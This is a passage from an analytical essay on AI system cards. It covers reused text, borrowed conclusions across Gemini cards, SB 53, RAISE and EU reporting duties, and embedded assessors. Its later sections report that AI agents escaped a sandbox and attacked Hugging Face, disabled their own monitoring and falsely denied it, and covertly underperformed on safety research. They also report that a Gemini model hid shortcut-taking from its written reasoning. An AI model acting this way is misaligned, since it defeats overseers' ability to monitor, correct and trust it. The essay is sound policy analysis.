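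A fixed set of tests can also miss a danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, which a rule based only on test scores would not have required. The framework therefore allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include warning signs that nobody thought to test for.

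The best defence of vague thresholds is that their exact position matters less if a developer applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule a capability out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex. In December 2025, OpenAI also said it was planning as though each new model might reach the High capability level in cybersecurity.

This defence depends on the developer being equally cautious when caution hurts its business more. Filters for dangerous requests annoy some customers, but the developer can still sell the model. Misalignment safeguards for internal use, or a halt to development, slow the company's own research. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is worrying because OpenAI gave itself the benefit of the doubt on that kind of safeguard.

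The problems with numbers are a reason not to let a score decide a rating automatically, but they do not justify keeping the thresholds secret. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds before it tests a model, and a high score can lead the Safety Advisory Group to ask for deeper study. It could publish those thresholds in each card, replace them as the tests age, and give its reasons whenever its final judgement does not follow the scores. Readers could then see whether GPT-5.2-Codex had missed a High rating by three attempts or by a wide margin, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from the thresholds.

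## Text repeated from one model to the next

Developers usually start a new system card from the last one, and much of the repeated text is appropriate. OpenAI describes its set of 108 laboratory questions in almost the same words each time because the questions are the same. If it rewrote the description for every model, readers would have to work out whether the test had also changed.

Boilerplate is text that could appear unchanged in a report on a different model. The description of the 108 questions is boilerplate by this definition, but that is not in itself a fault, because a description of a test or safeguard should stay the same for as long as the test or safeguard does. A rating and the reasoning behind it, however, should come from an examination of the new model.

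Caveats are harder to classify. OpenAI's warning that its simulated networks have no defenders applies to every model it tests on them. Readers need the warning, but it cannot explain why one model got a High rating and another did not.

### Counting shared phrases

One common way to measure repetition is to split each text into every run of five consecutive words. The similarity is the number of different runs found in both texts, divided by the number found in either. Here are two invented sentences:

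> In our tests the model solved 12 of the 60 hacking tasks.
>
> In our tests the model solved 55 of the 60 hacking tasks.

Each sentence has 12 words, so it has eight five-word runs. Three runs appear in both sentences: "in our tests the model", "our tests the model solved" and "of the 60 hacking tasks". The other five in each sentence contain the number that changed, so there are 13 different runs in all and the similarity is 3/13, or 23%.

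The same change barely affects the score of a longer text. If a developer replaces "below" with "above" in the middle of a 1,000-word report, only five of the 996 runs change. The two versions score 991/1,001, or 99%, although they reach opposite conclusions. A high score therefore proves that the developer reused text, but not that the report lacks substance. A low score proves little, because sentences such as "We are confident in our safeguards" and "Our protections give us confidence" mean nearly the same thing but have no run in common. The measure is best used to find passages worth reading side by side.

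No widely known study has measured text reuse across system cards in general. The evidence here comes from a few cards by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

### What changes in company filings reveal

Researchers have studied repetition more thoroughly in the quarterly and annual reports that American listed companies must file. According to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, the annual reports of 2014 were more than six times as long as those of 1995.

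*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies that had changed the text of their reports with those that had left it mostly alone. An investor who bought shares in the "nonchangers" and bet against the "changers" would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond the normal return for the risk. Changes in the annual reports also helped predict later earnings and bankruptcies. The most informative changes concerned senior executives, lawsuits and the section on risk factors. Share prices did not react when the reports came out but moved later, when the underlying news became public, which suggests that investors had not compared the new text with the old.

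Repetition was useful in these filings because, when most of the text stayed the same, a change was informative and a lack of change was mildly good news.

The advice to compare each document with the one before it also applies to system cards, but unchanged text in them is not reassuring. A company may repeat its section on risks a year later because it is still the same company and nothing has happened. A new model is a different product, which the developer usually advertises as more capable than the last, so the developer needs new evidence to repeat its conclusion about danger.

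Companies also have a stronger reason to update their text. Investors can sue them for omitting foreseeable problems, which pushes them to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). Finally, Cohen and colleagues could check their results against two decades of share prices. There are far fewer system cards, and no comparable record of harm to test them against.

### OpenAI's coding models

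OpenAI published cards for two coding models a month apart: the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) on 18 November and the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, on 18 December. Each has a short paragraph near the start that gives the model's ratings. The two paragraphs differ only in the model's name and a phrase about safeguards. Of the 87 distinct five-word sequences in the two paragraphs, 70 (80%) appear in both.

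Both cards also contain a sentence describing the model as stronger in cybersecurity than its predecessors but below the High threshold. OpenAI had already used that sentence for GPT-5-Codex in September.

The test results behind the sentence had changed substantially. Irregular, the outside security firm, reported that the average success rate on simulated network attacks rose from 37% for the November model to 79% for the December one, and the rate on finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 41% to 80%. Some of this increase probably came from better elicitation, because in November Irregular had not made full use of a feature that lets the model work for longer. But Irregular also left out the easy challenges in December, which should have lowered the scores. On OpenAI's own Cyber Range, the new model did slightly worse, passing eight of 11 scenarios compared with the old model's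 nine.

OpenAI may have been right to keep both models below High, but the November card gives more detail than the December card about how it decided. The November card includes Irregular's view that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It also lists the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, such as harder cybersecurity tests and faster work on safeguards. The December card omits both and has only a sentence about a review by the group and OpenAI's leadership.

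Small leftover errors, none of which misleads readers about risk, suggest that nobody reread the carried-over text closely. OpenAI announced "a new destructive actions evaluation" in its November 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 cards. Both 2025 cards describe a coding test as if ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, were taking it. In the November card, the number 38 appears in the middle of a sentence, apparently a page number from an older document.

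The same template worked well in February, when OpenAI kept the list of the tests' limitations for GPT-5.3-Codex but changed the verdict to High. It explained that earlier models had missed at least one threshold and wrote that "this has changed". Anyone who compared the cards could find the change quickly, as with a revised risk section in a company filing. But the new text was no more accurate than the old. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved the Leaked Token scenario, while the table in the same card lists GPT-5.2-Codex as the model that solved it.

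Some passages have lasted much longer. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI explained that it had introduced a harder set of test conversations because models were doing too well on the old one. It gave nearly the same explanation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This repetition is harmless because the passage describes the test rather than the model. The Astra card also opens with findings specific to Astra, including the unwelcome one that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

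### Conclusions borrowed from earlier Gemini models

Google DeepMind has repeated a more important finding, that a model is below its capability thresholds. The table shows the source of that finding in six cards. The last column gives the change in how often each model broke Google's content rules in automated multilingual tests, compared with an earlier model. A rise means the model did worse.

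| Model | Card | Basis for the finding on thresholds | Change in multilingual failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Results for Gemini 3 Pro | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own tests | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cybersecurity tests | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cybersecurity tests | −5.45 |
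| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own tests | −0.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash | +5.4 |

Reusing a conclusion about one model for another can be sound. Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) that the new model was unlikely to reach any threshold because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none. OpenAI similarly treated most of its results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power per question. It tested the Pro version separately where it thought the extra power might matter.

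The reasoning became weaker in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), because the company no longer argued that the new model was less capable. It wrote that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the company's safety framework compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two months later, the company used almost the same paragraph in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The two paragraphs are 68% similar, or 86% if the new model's version number is ignored.

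In both paragraphs, Google DeepMind explained that it had relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro because that was its "most generally capable model" when it published the card. But 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the July card, including MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, where it scored 63.9% against 42.6%. AI research is one of the areas the safety framework covers, yet the card does not explain why a score 50% higher was not a material increase. Google chose which benchmarks to show, and 3.1 Pro may have been better at other things, but the card gives no example.

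Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the company's general approach. The company sets an "alert threshold" below each capability threshold. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will stay under the capability threshold. This is a reasonable way to avoid running a full set of tests for every small update. It also explains why the company tested 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash separately in cybersecurity, where earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold.

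Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which covers the next full round of tests, reports that the model did not reach any capability threshold. It was built on 3.6 Flash and was generally more capable, so Google's conclusion about 3.6 Flash was probably correct. But 3.7 Flash did reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. Some expert testers got accurate, usable information on every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind had published the card for 3.6 Flash only 23 days earlier, according to the dates in its index. Readers of that card could not know whether 3.6 Flash had also reached the alert threshold, and Google may not have known either.

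Three weeks after 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again relied on an earlier model's results. It used those for 3.7 Flash in every area and mentioned no extra tests. The rule the company set out in February allowed this only where the earlier model was below the alert threshold, and 3.7 Flash had exceeded two of these thresholds. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April, so the rule may have changed, and a model released so soon after the last may differ little from it. Still, the card offers no evidence beyond the company's statement that there was no material increase.

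The content safety results show how stock wording can hide a change. In all six cards, Google DeepMind states that a manual review found the failures to be "overwhelmingly" false positives or "not egregious". It used this wording when multilingual failures rose by 0.1 points in December 2025 and again when they rose by 5.4 points in September 2026. It acknowledged the second rise, calling it slight, but did not say how many failures its staff had reviewed or what the worst ones were. Readers therefore cannot tell whether staff reviewed the failures more closely after the larger rise.

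The fixed layout also doesn't make the cards easy to compare. Google DeepMind reports only how much a rate has changed from an earlier model, not the rate itself. In every card, it warns that it has improved the tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in previous cards.

### References back to older cards

Google DeepMind often replaces a section of a model card with a link to an earlier model's card. To find out what data Gemini 3.8 Flash was trained on, a reader must follow links through the cards for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to the card for 3 Pro. Linking keeps cards short and avoids the copying errors found in OpenAI's cards. Google DeepMind also intended its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) to give more information about the whole model family than earlier cards had.

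The old card may no longer be accurate for the new model. Google DeepMind gives 3.8 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so its training data includes material from as late as that month. But Google DeepMind's index shows that the Gemini 3 Pro card, at the end of the chain, was last updated on 18 November 2025. That card therefore cannot describe all of 3.8 Flash's training data.

The links also contain errors. The training data entry in the 3 Flash card refers to "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different product, and the acceptable use entry in the 3.8 Flash card names 3.7 Flash. OpenAI also relies on earlier cards, though the problem is milder. It supports the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex is not meant for conversation by citing the older card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

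A short card can still be specific to its model. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi called the 3.1 Pro card "thin" and complained that it summarised the framework tests without details. The complaint is fair, but the summary includes results for that model, such as an average of 1.27 times the human baseline on a set of AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro.

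### A warning that disappeared

Developers can also mislead readers by leaving out something they should have repeated. In the February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it considered one of its biology tests saturated and no longer regarded it as a valid way to rule out dangerous ability. The test came from LAB-Bench, a public collection of questions about laboratory work.

Three months later, Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 card that its new models were below the threshold on this test. It did not repeat or mention its earlier warning. Someone who read only that card would have taken the result as evidence of safety, though Anthropic had recently rejected the test for that purpose.

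Anthropic may have had a good reason for the omission, such as a change in how it used the test, or an editor may have cut the sentence. The omission mattered mainly for Claude Sonnet 4, since Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 anyway.

Counting shared phrases would not have revealed that the Claude 4 card dropped a warning from the previous card. The deletion made the two cards less similar, so the Claude 4 card would look slightly more original by that measure. A reader has to notice that the warning is missing, which is harder than noticing a new sentence.

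OpenAI has handled the same situation better in some of its 2026 cards. In the Astra card, it named two tests of resistance to hidden instructions that it had dropped and explained in one sentence that recent models had saturated them. In the GPT-5.5 card, it named two tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning and explained, also in one sentence, that it had stopped using them because of grading problems.

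## Legal duties, defensive wording and admissions

Until 2026, a developer that published a thin or late system card broke a promise at most, but now it may also break the law. Legal duties could make the documents fuller, since regulators can punish omissions, but also more guarded, since a company's lawyers will read each sentence as possible evidence against it.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish a "transparency report" by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report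 must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information counts as a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports.

"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, a model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape control. Much of a typical system card, including the tests for disallowed content, therefore remains voluntary.

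New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Whole paragraphs of the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, match the Californian text, but one small change could matter. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" matters such as thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's financial regulator can also make rules under the act, so it could later decide how much detail is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law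 on the same subjects.

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign the code to send a "Model Report" to the EU's AI Office. The report must include all relevant test results, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail.

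These demands closely match what Reed and colleagues found missing from the spring 2025 reports. But only the AI Office is entitled to the full report. The public gets a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk.

The table compares the main rules. The EU fines are in the act itself, in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
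|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the report on a model | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Deadline | Release | Release | Release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | For the AI Office, only what national security laws require; for the public, also sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards |
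| Penalty for misleading statements | Up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, with the same exception | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; also applies to incomplete information |
| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No separate fine, unless the developer also infringes the act |

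The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can incur it, although a company can incur it more than once. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York had planned to charge $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the March amendments cut these amounts to $1 million and $3 million. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

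### What a careful lawyer would advise

SB 53's publication deadline is the easiest rule to follow, and it addresses the complaint about late publication fairly well. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use the model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exception could still cover a small preview, but few lawyers would now tell a client that everyone who used the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was an evaluator.

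SB 53 is much weaker on detail. It requires "summaries" without setting their length or contents, and it only encourages developers to match industry best practice. A sentence reporting that a model stayed below the company's cybersecurity threshold could probably pass as a summary of the result.

The rule on redactions makes short summaries even more attractive. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to explain information it never included, so a lawyer who was nervous about some detail of a test would rather leave it out of the draft than redact it later.

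The effect of the ban on misleading statements is harder to predict. A specific claim can turn out to be false, while "appropriate safeguards are in place" is hard to disprove, which favours empty paragraphs like the one the invented developer of Corvid 2 might publish. But a confident reassurance is risky if the company's own tests suggest otherwise, and an accurate sentence can still mislead if it leaves out the worst result. A lawyer who knew of that result would probably want it somewhere in the card, though not necessarily near the front. Simula complained that Anthropic had placed an unwelcome finding beneath a reassuring headline in the Claude Mythos 5 card. That complaint fits this pattern, but there is no evidence that lawyers were responsible.

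Cautious wording can also be the most informative available. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a High cybersecurity capability in GPT-5.3-Codex. A lawyer would like that sentence because it is hard to attack, but it is also an honest description of weak evidence, which a safety researcher would value.

Two further provisions of SB 53 encourage accuracy. The first lets a company defend a mistaken statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, which gives the company a reason to keep evidence for everything it publishes. The second protects employees who assess these risks from punishment if they report violations to the state's attorney general. These employees know what the tests found, so they may see problems in a vague card that outsiders would accept.

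Because the state can fine a company for breaking a framework the company wrote itself, the company has a reason to keep its commitments vague. A promise to take "proportionate measures" would be harder to enforce than a promise to stop work at a particular test score. OpenAI has already defended itself over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own wording ambiguous. If courts accept that defence, companies will learn that ambiguity protects them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed, but does not prohibit weakening it.

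New York's "in detail" wording and the regulator's power to make rules, if used, could counter this. Davis Wright Tremaine's advice to clients suggests how companies may approach the law in the meantime. The firm recommends that they carry out risk assessments and keep proper records. It also suggests that large developers consider whether to negotiate a schedule for sending the state fewer summaries of the risks from internal use. This is ordinary advice to a regulated business, but it includes a way to file less. The firm adds that the federal government may challenge both state laws, which gives companies another reason to do only what the laws require.

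The EU code removes most of these choices in reports to the AI Office, but it may lead developers to write a full report for the office and a separate summary for the public. The two have to be consistent, and the safest way to ensure that is to claim very little in the summary. But once staff have written the full report, publishing more of it takes little extra work.

The code also formally allows a signatory to rely on the results for an earlier model, as Google DeepMind has done with its Flash models. The signatory must show that the earlier model meets the code's criteria for a safe reference and that the new one is at least as safe. It then does not have to publish a summary for the new model.

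The AI Office may not have enough staff to read the reports closely. When the code came out, the independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote that the office had excellent staff, but not many, and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. The experts wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only five to 15 companies, which would keep the reading manageable, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the act's computing threshold. Edelman's research on judges who took employers' procedures at face value is a reason to take the staffing problem seriously.

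Based on their wording, the two state laws should make system cards more timely and somewhat more accurate, but not much more detailed. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing cards from before and after January 2026. OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the card still included a damaging admission about the monitoring of internal use. This is one piece of evidence that legal duties do not immediately stop a company from making such disclosures. Lawyers at other companies have presumably noticed how critics used that admission.

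### The July 2026 attack and SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and it concerned the law's duty to report incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the order of events. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the company's own testing. OpenAI then disclosed its part. It had switched off the filters that normally prevent its models from attacking computers, to measure how well they could hack.

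California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and the act recognises four kinds:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
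- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt in the July attack, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident do not apply. The law excludes evaluations only for the fourth kind, and only if they were designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED was too broad in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. The attack could arguably count if the models deceived OpenAI in order to escape and this raised the risk of catastrophe enough. Both conditions are doubtful, and the usual view is that the attack fell outside the law.

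A signatory of the EU code would have had a clearer duty. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if no one was injured.

Even if either system had required a report, the public might not have learned of the incident if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The EU reports go to officials. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with the summaries of internal risks that large developers submit every three months. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, but only in aggregated form and without names.

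OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first big AI company to do so. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models getting around a developer's own security. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for companies to be required to disclose such attacks. Monitoring would help a company notice an attack sooner, but would not by itself inform anyone outside the company.

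With this request, OpenAI changed its position. A year earlier, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), had asked the governor in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international arrangements. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it. In August 2026 it called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

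Some observers suspected OpenAI of self-interest. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that new duties could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. He added that the protections might still be necessary. SB 53 weakens the moat argument by placing its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, though the argument would become stronger if California extended those duties to smaller developers. The Next Web reports a different objection from the journalist Pranav Dixit, who said that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as alarmingly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

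Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. In September, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and signed a narrower one that did not cover the OpenAI attack, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

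### Disclosures that hurt the company

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google each published several facts that make them look careless, which suggests that developers do not write only to protect themselves. Courts give extra weight to such admissions because people seldom invent facts against themselves.

OpenAI has been disclosing incidents of misbehaviour by its agents, 19 in total according to Fortune's October 2026 article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, most of them from May or June. ABC News's October 2026 report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two more recent incidents, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring systems. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI offered a fairly innocent explanation, that the agents had been too persistent, but conceded that it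 found no explanation satisfying.

A second disclosure concerned OpenAI's own safety research. In its November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding work presented as safety research than on matched work presented as research into making models more capable. The model did not disclose this to users, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect it. OpenAI could not establish the exact cause.

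Google admitted a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then wrote about shortcuts much less often, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, so it had not necessarily stopped taking them. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning to supervise the model would have been falsely reassured.

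The weakness of voluntary admissions is that the company chooses them, so readers see 19 cases without knowing how many there were in all. KQED similarly noted that companies that had disclosed nothing in July may still have had incidents. Within days, Meta, which had earlier been silent, and Anthropic disclosed escapes of their own, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI also published most of the 19 cases months after they happened. One OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

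The admissions also differ in how strongly they show candour. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence, since the victim had already announced the breach and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. The account also advertised the models' skill, as Dixit suggested. Google's disclosure of its training error is better evidence, because outsiders were unlikely to discover the error. Even so, Google used it to support its existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so the admission also reflected well on the company.

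The report on covert underperformance is the hardest to explain as self-protection. OpenAI reported a fault in its most advanced line of models, a failure of its own monitoring and an unanswered question about the cause. A competitor could quote any of these to a customer. OpenAI did write that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right, which makes the finding slightly less damaging, but it did not excuse the concealment.

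Some disclosures have consequences beyond a company's reputation. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that in early October OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. This suggests that OpenAI does not write its test reports purely for show, since a company that did would have found a way to pass.

These cases are enough to reject the strongest version of the charge, that developers publish only what protects them. They are weaker evidence that system cards are candid, because a company can be frank about a past incident and still be guarded in a card. It publishes an account of the incident after deciding what to do about it, and the account does not usually put a product at risk. A card, however, has to be ready on launch day, when an awkward sentence may delay a sale.

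Selective disclosure also gives companies a reason to publish less. OpenAI now has a public count of its agents' failures, while a competitor that publishes nothing appears to have had none. If customers and politicians compare the two, OpenAI will look worse because it was more open. A common definition of an incident, with a duty to publish on fixed dates, would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first. SB 53 provides the fixed dates, but California's yearly report will not name companies, so nobody will be able to use it to compare them.

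### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports that OpenAI publishes at launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Few people were better placed to criticise those reports, but Constantin's summary of the essay contains no criticism of them.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and argued that this was no longer good enough as AI became more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where engineers plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort, but wrote that OpenAI was not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Digital Market Reports' October 2026 article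 *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* adds that he called its culture "broken".

His resignation is not testimony that the reports were misleading, and his remarks about his colleagues suggest that the people involved were trying to do the job properly. But it does bear on the reports indirectly. A report can only describe the tests that staff had time to run, so a company in a hurry may accurately report rushed work. This is an inference from his complaint about pace, and he may not share it.

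In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That last assurance is hard to reconcile with what happened in July, when two of its models plainly exceeded the controls around them, though OpenAI may have been describing its plans.

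### Assessors and auditors inside the companies

Outsiders who can see a company's records can test its published claims in ways that readers of a system card cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an evaluation group, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published the same month, compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports.

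Unlike a bank examiner, however, METR has no legal authority and is there at Anthropic's invitation. Kalev and Dobbin's findings on employment law suggest that such authority matters. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish severe criticism. The ban on vetoes helps, but it won't be proven until METR publishes a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if it moved an assessor's criticism from before a launch to after it. The scope also matters, because an assessor cannot report on parts of the company it has not seen.

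METR now works inside both companies, which suggests that few groups can do this work. It also makes the terms of the work more important, including how the assessors are chosen and paid, which Staufer and colleagues found missing from earlier outside evaluations. If the new assessors published those terms and listed what they could and could not see, readers would know how much weight to give their reports.

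In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Reuters' December 2026 report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. An audit of internal controls may also check only whether staff followed the procedure, as Haddon-Cave found with military safety cases.

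State legislators had earlier planned to require audits. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to allow time to train enough auditors. The final law has no such requirement. New York dropped a similar one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the version first signed, under which developers would have had to publish a summary of each audit. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that California's proposed Assure Act would make those auditors independent and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging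 Face.

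## Whether scorecards show the documents converging

Scorecards rate many developers against one set of indicators, mostly using public documents. This allows comparisons across companies that an assessor inside one company can't make, though that assessor can check the company's claims against its records. The ratings are the broadest evidence available on whether system cards and safety frameworks are becoming more alike, and whether developers are settling on generic text that protects them and tells readers little.

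### Three kinds of convergence

The documents could be converging in form, in quality or in what they leave out, and different data would show each.

- Documents are similar in form if they use the same headings and cover the same topics. To show convergence, someone would have to list the headings and topics in each developer's documents every year and find that the lists overlapped more and more.
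- They are similar in quality if they are about equally informative. Scores for the same companies on the same indicators would move closer together.
- They have similar gaps if they all lack the same information. Results for individual indicators would show that no company met certain ones, and the number of such indicators would grow.

It is harmless for the documents to share a common form. Whether similar quality is good depends on whether the weakest developers caught up or the strongest stopped trying. Shared gaps would support the critics most, because a developer has little reason to publish something awkward that none of its competitors publishes. However, developers may also leave out the same thing because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

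### Openness since 2023

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have rated AI companies' openness three times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release, so safety testing is only part of the score.

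The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025. They added topics, such as how companies monitor use of their models, and required more useful information on some existing topics.

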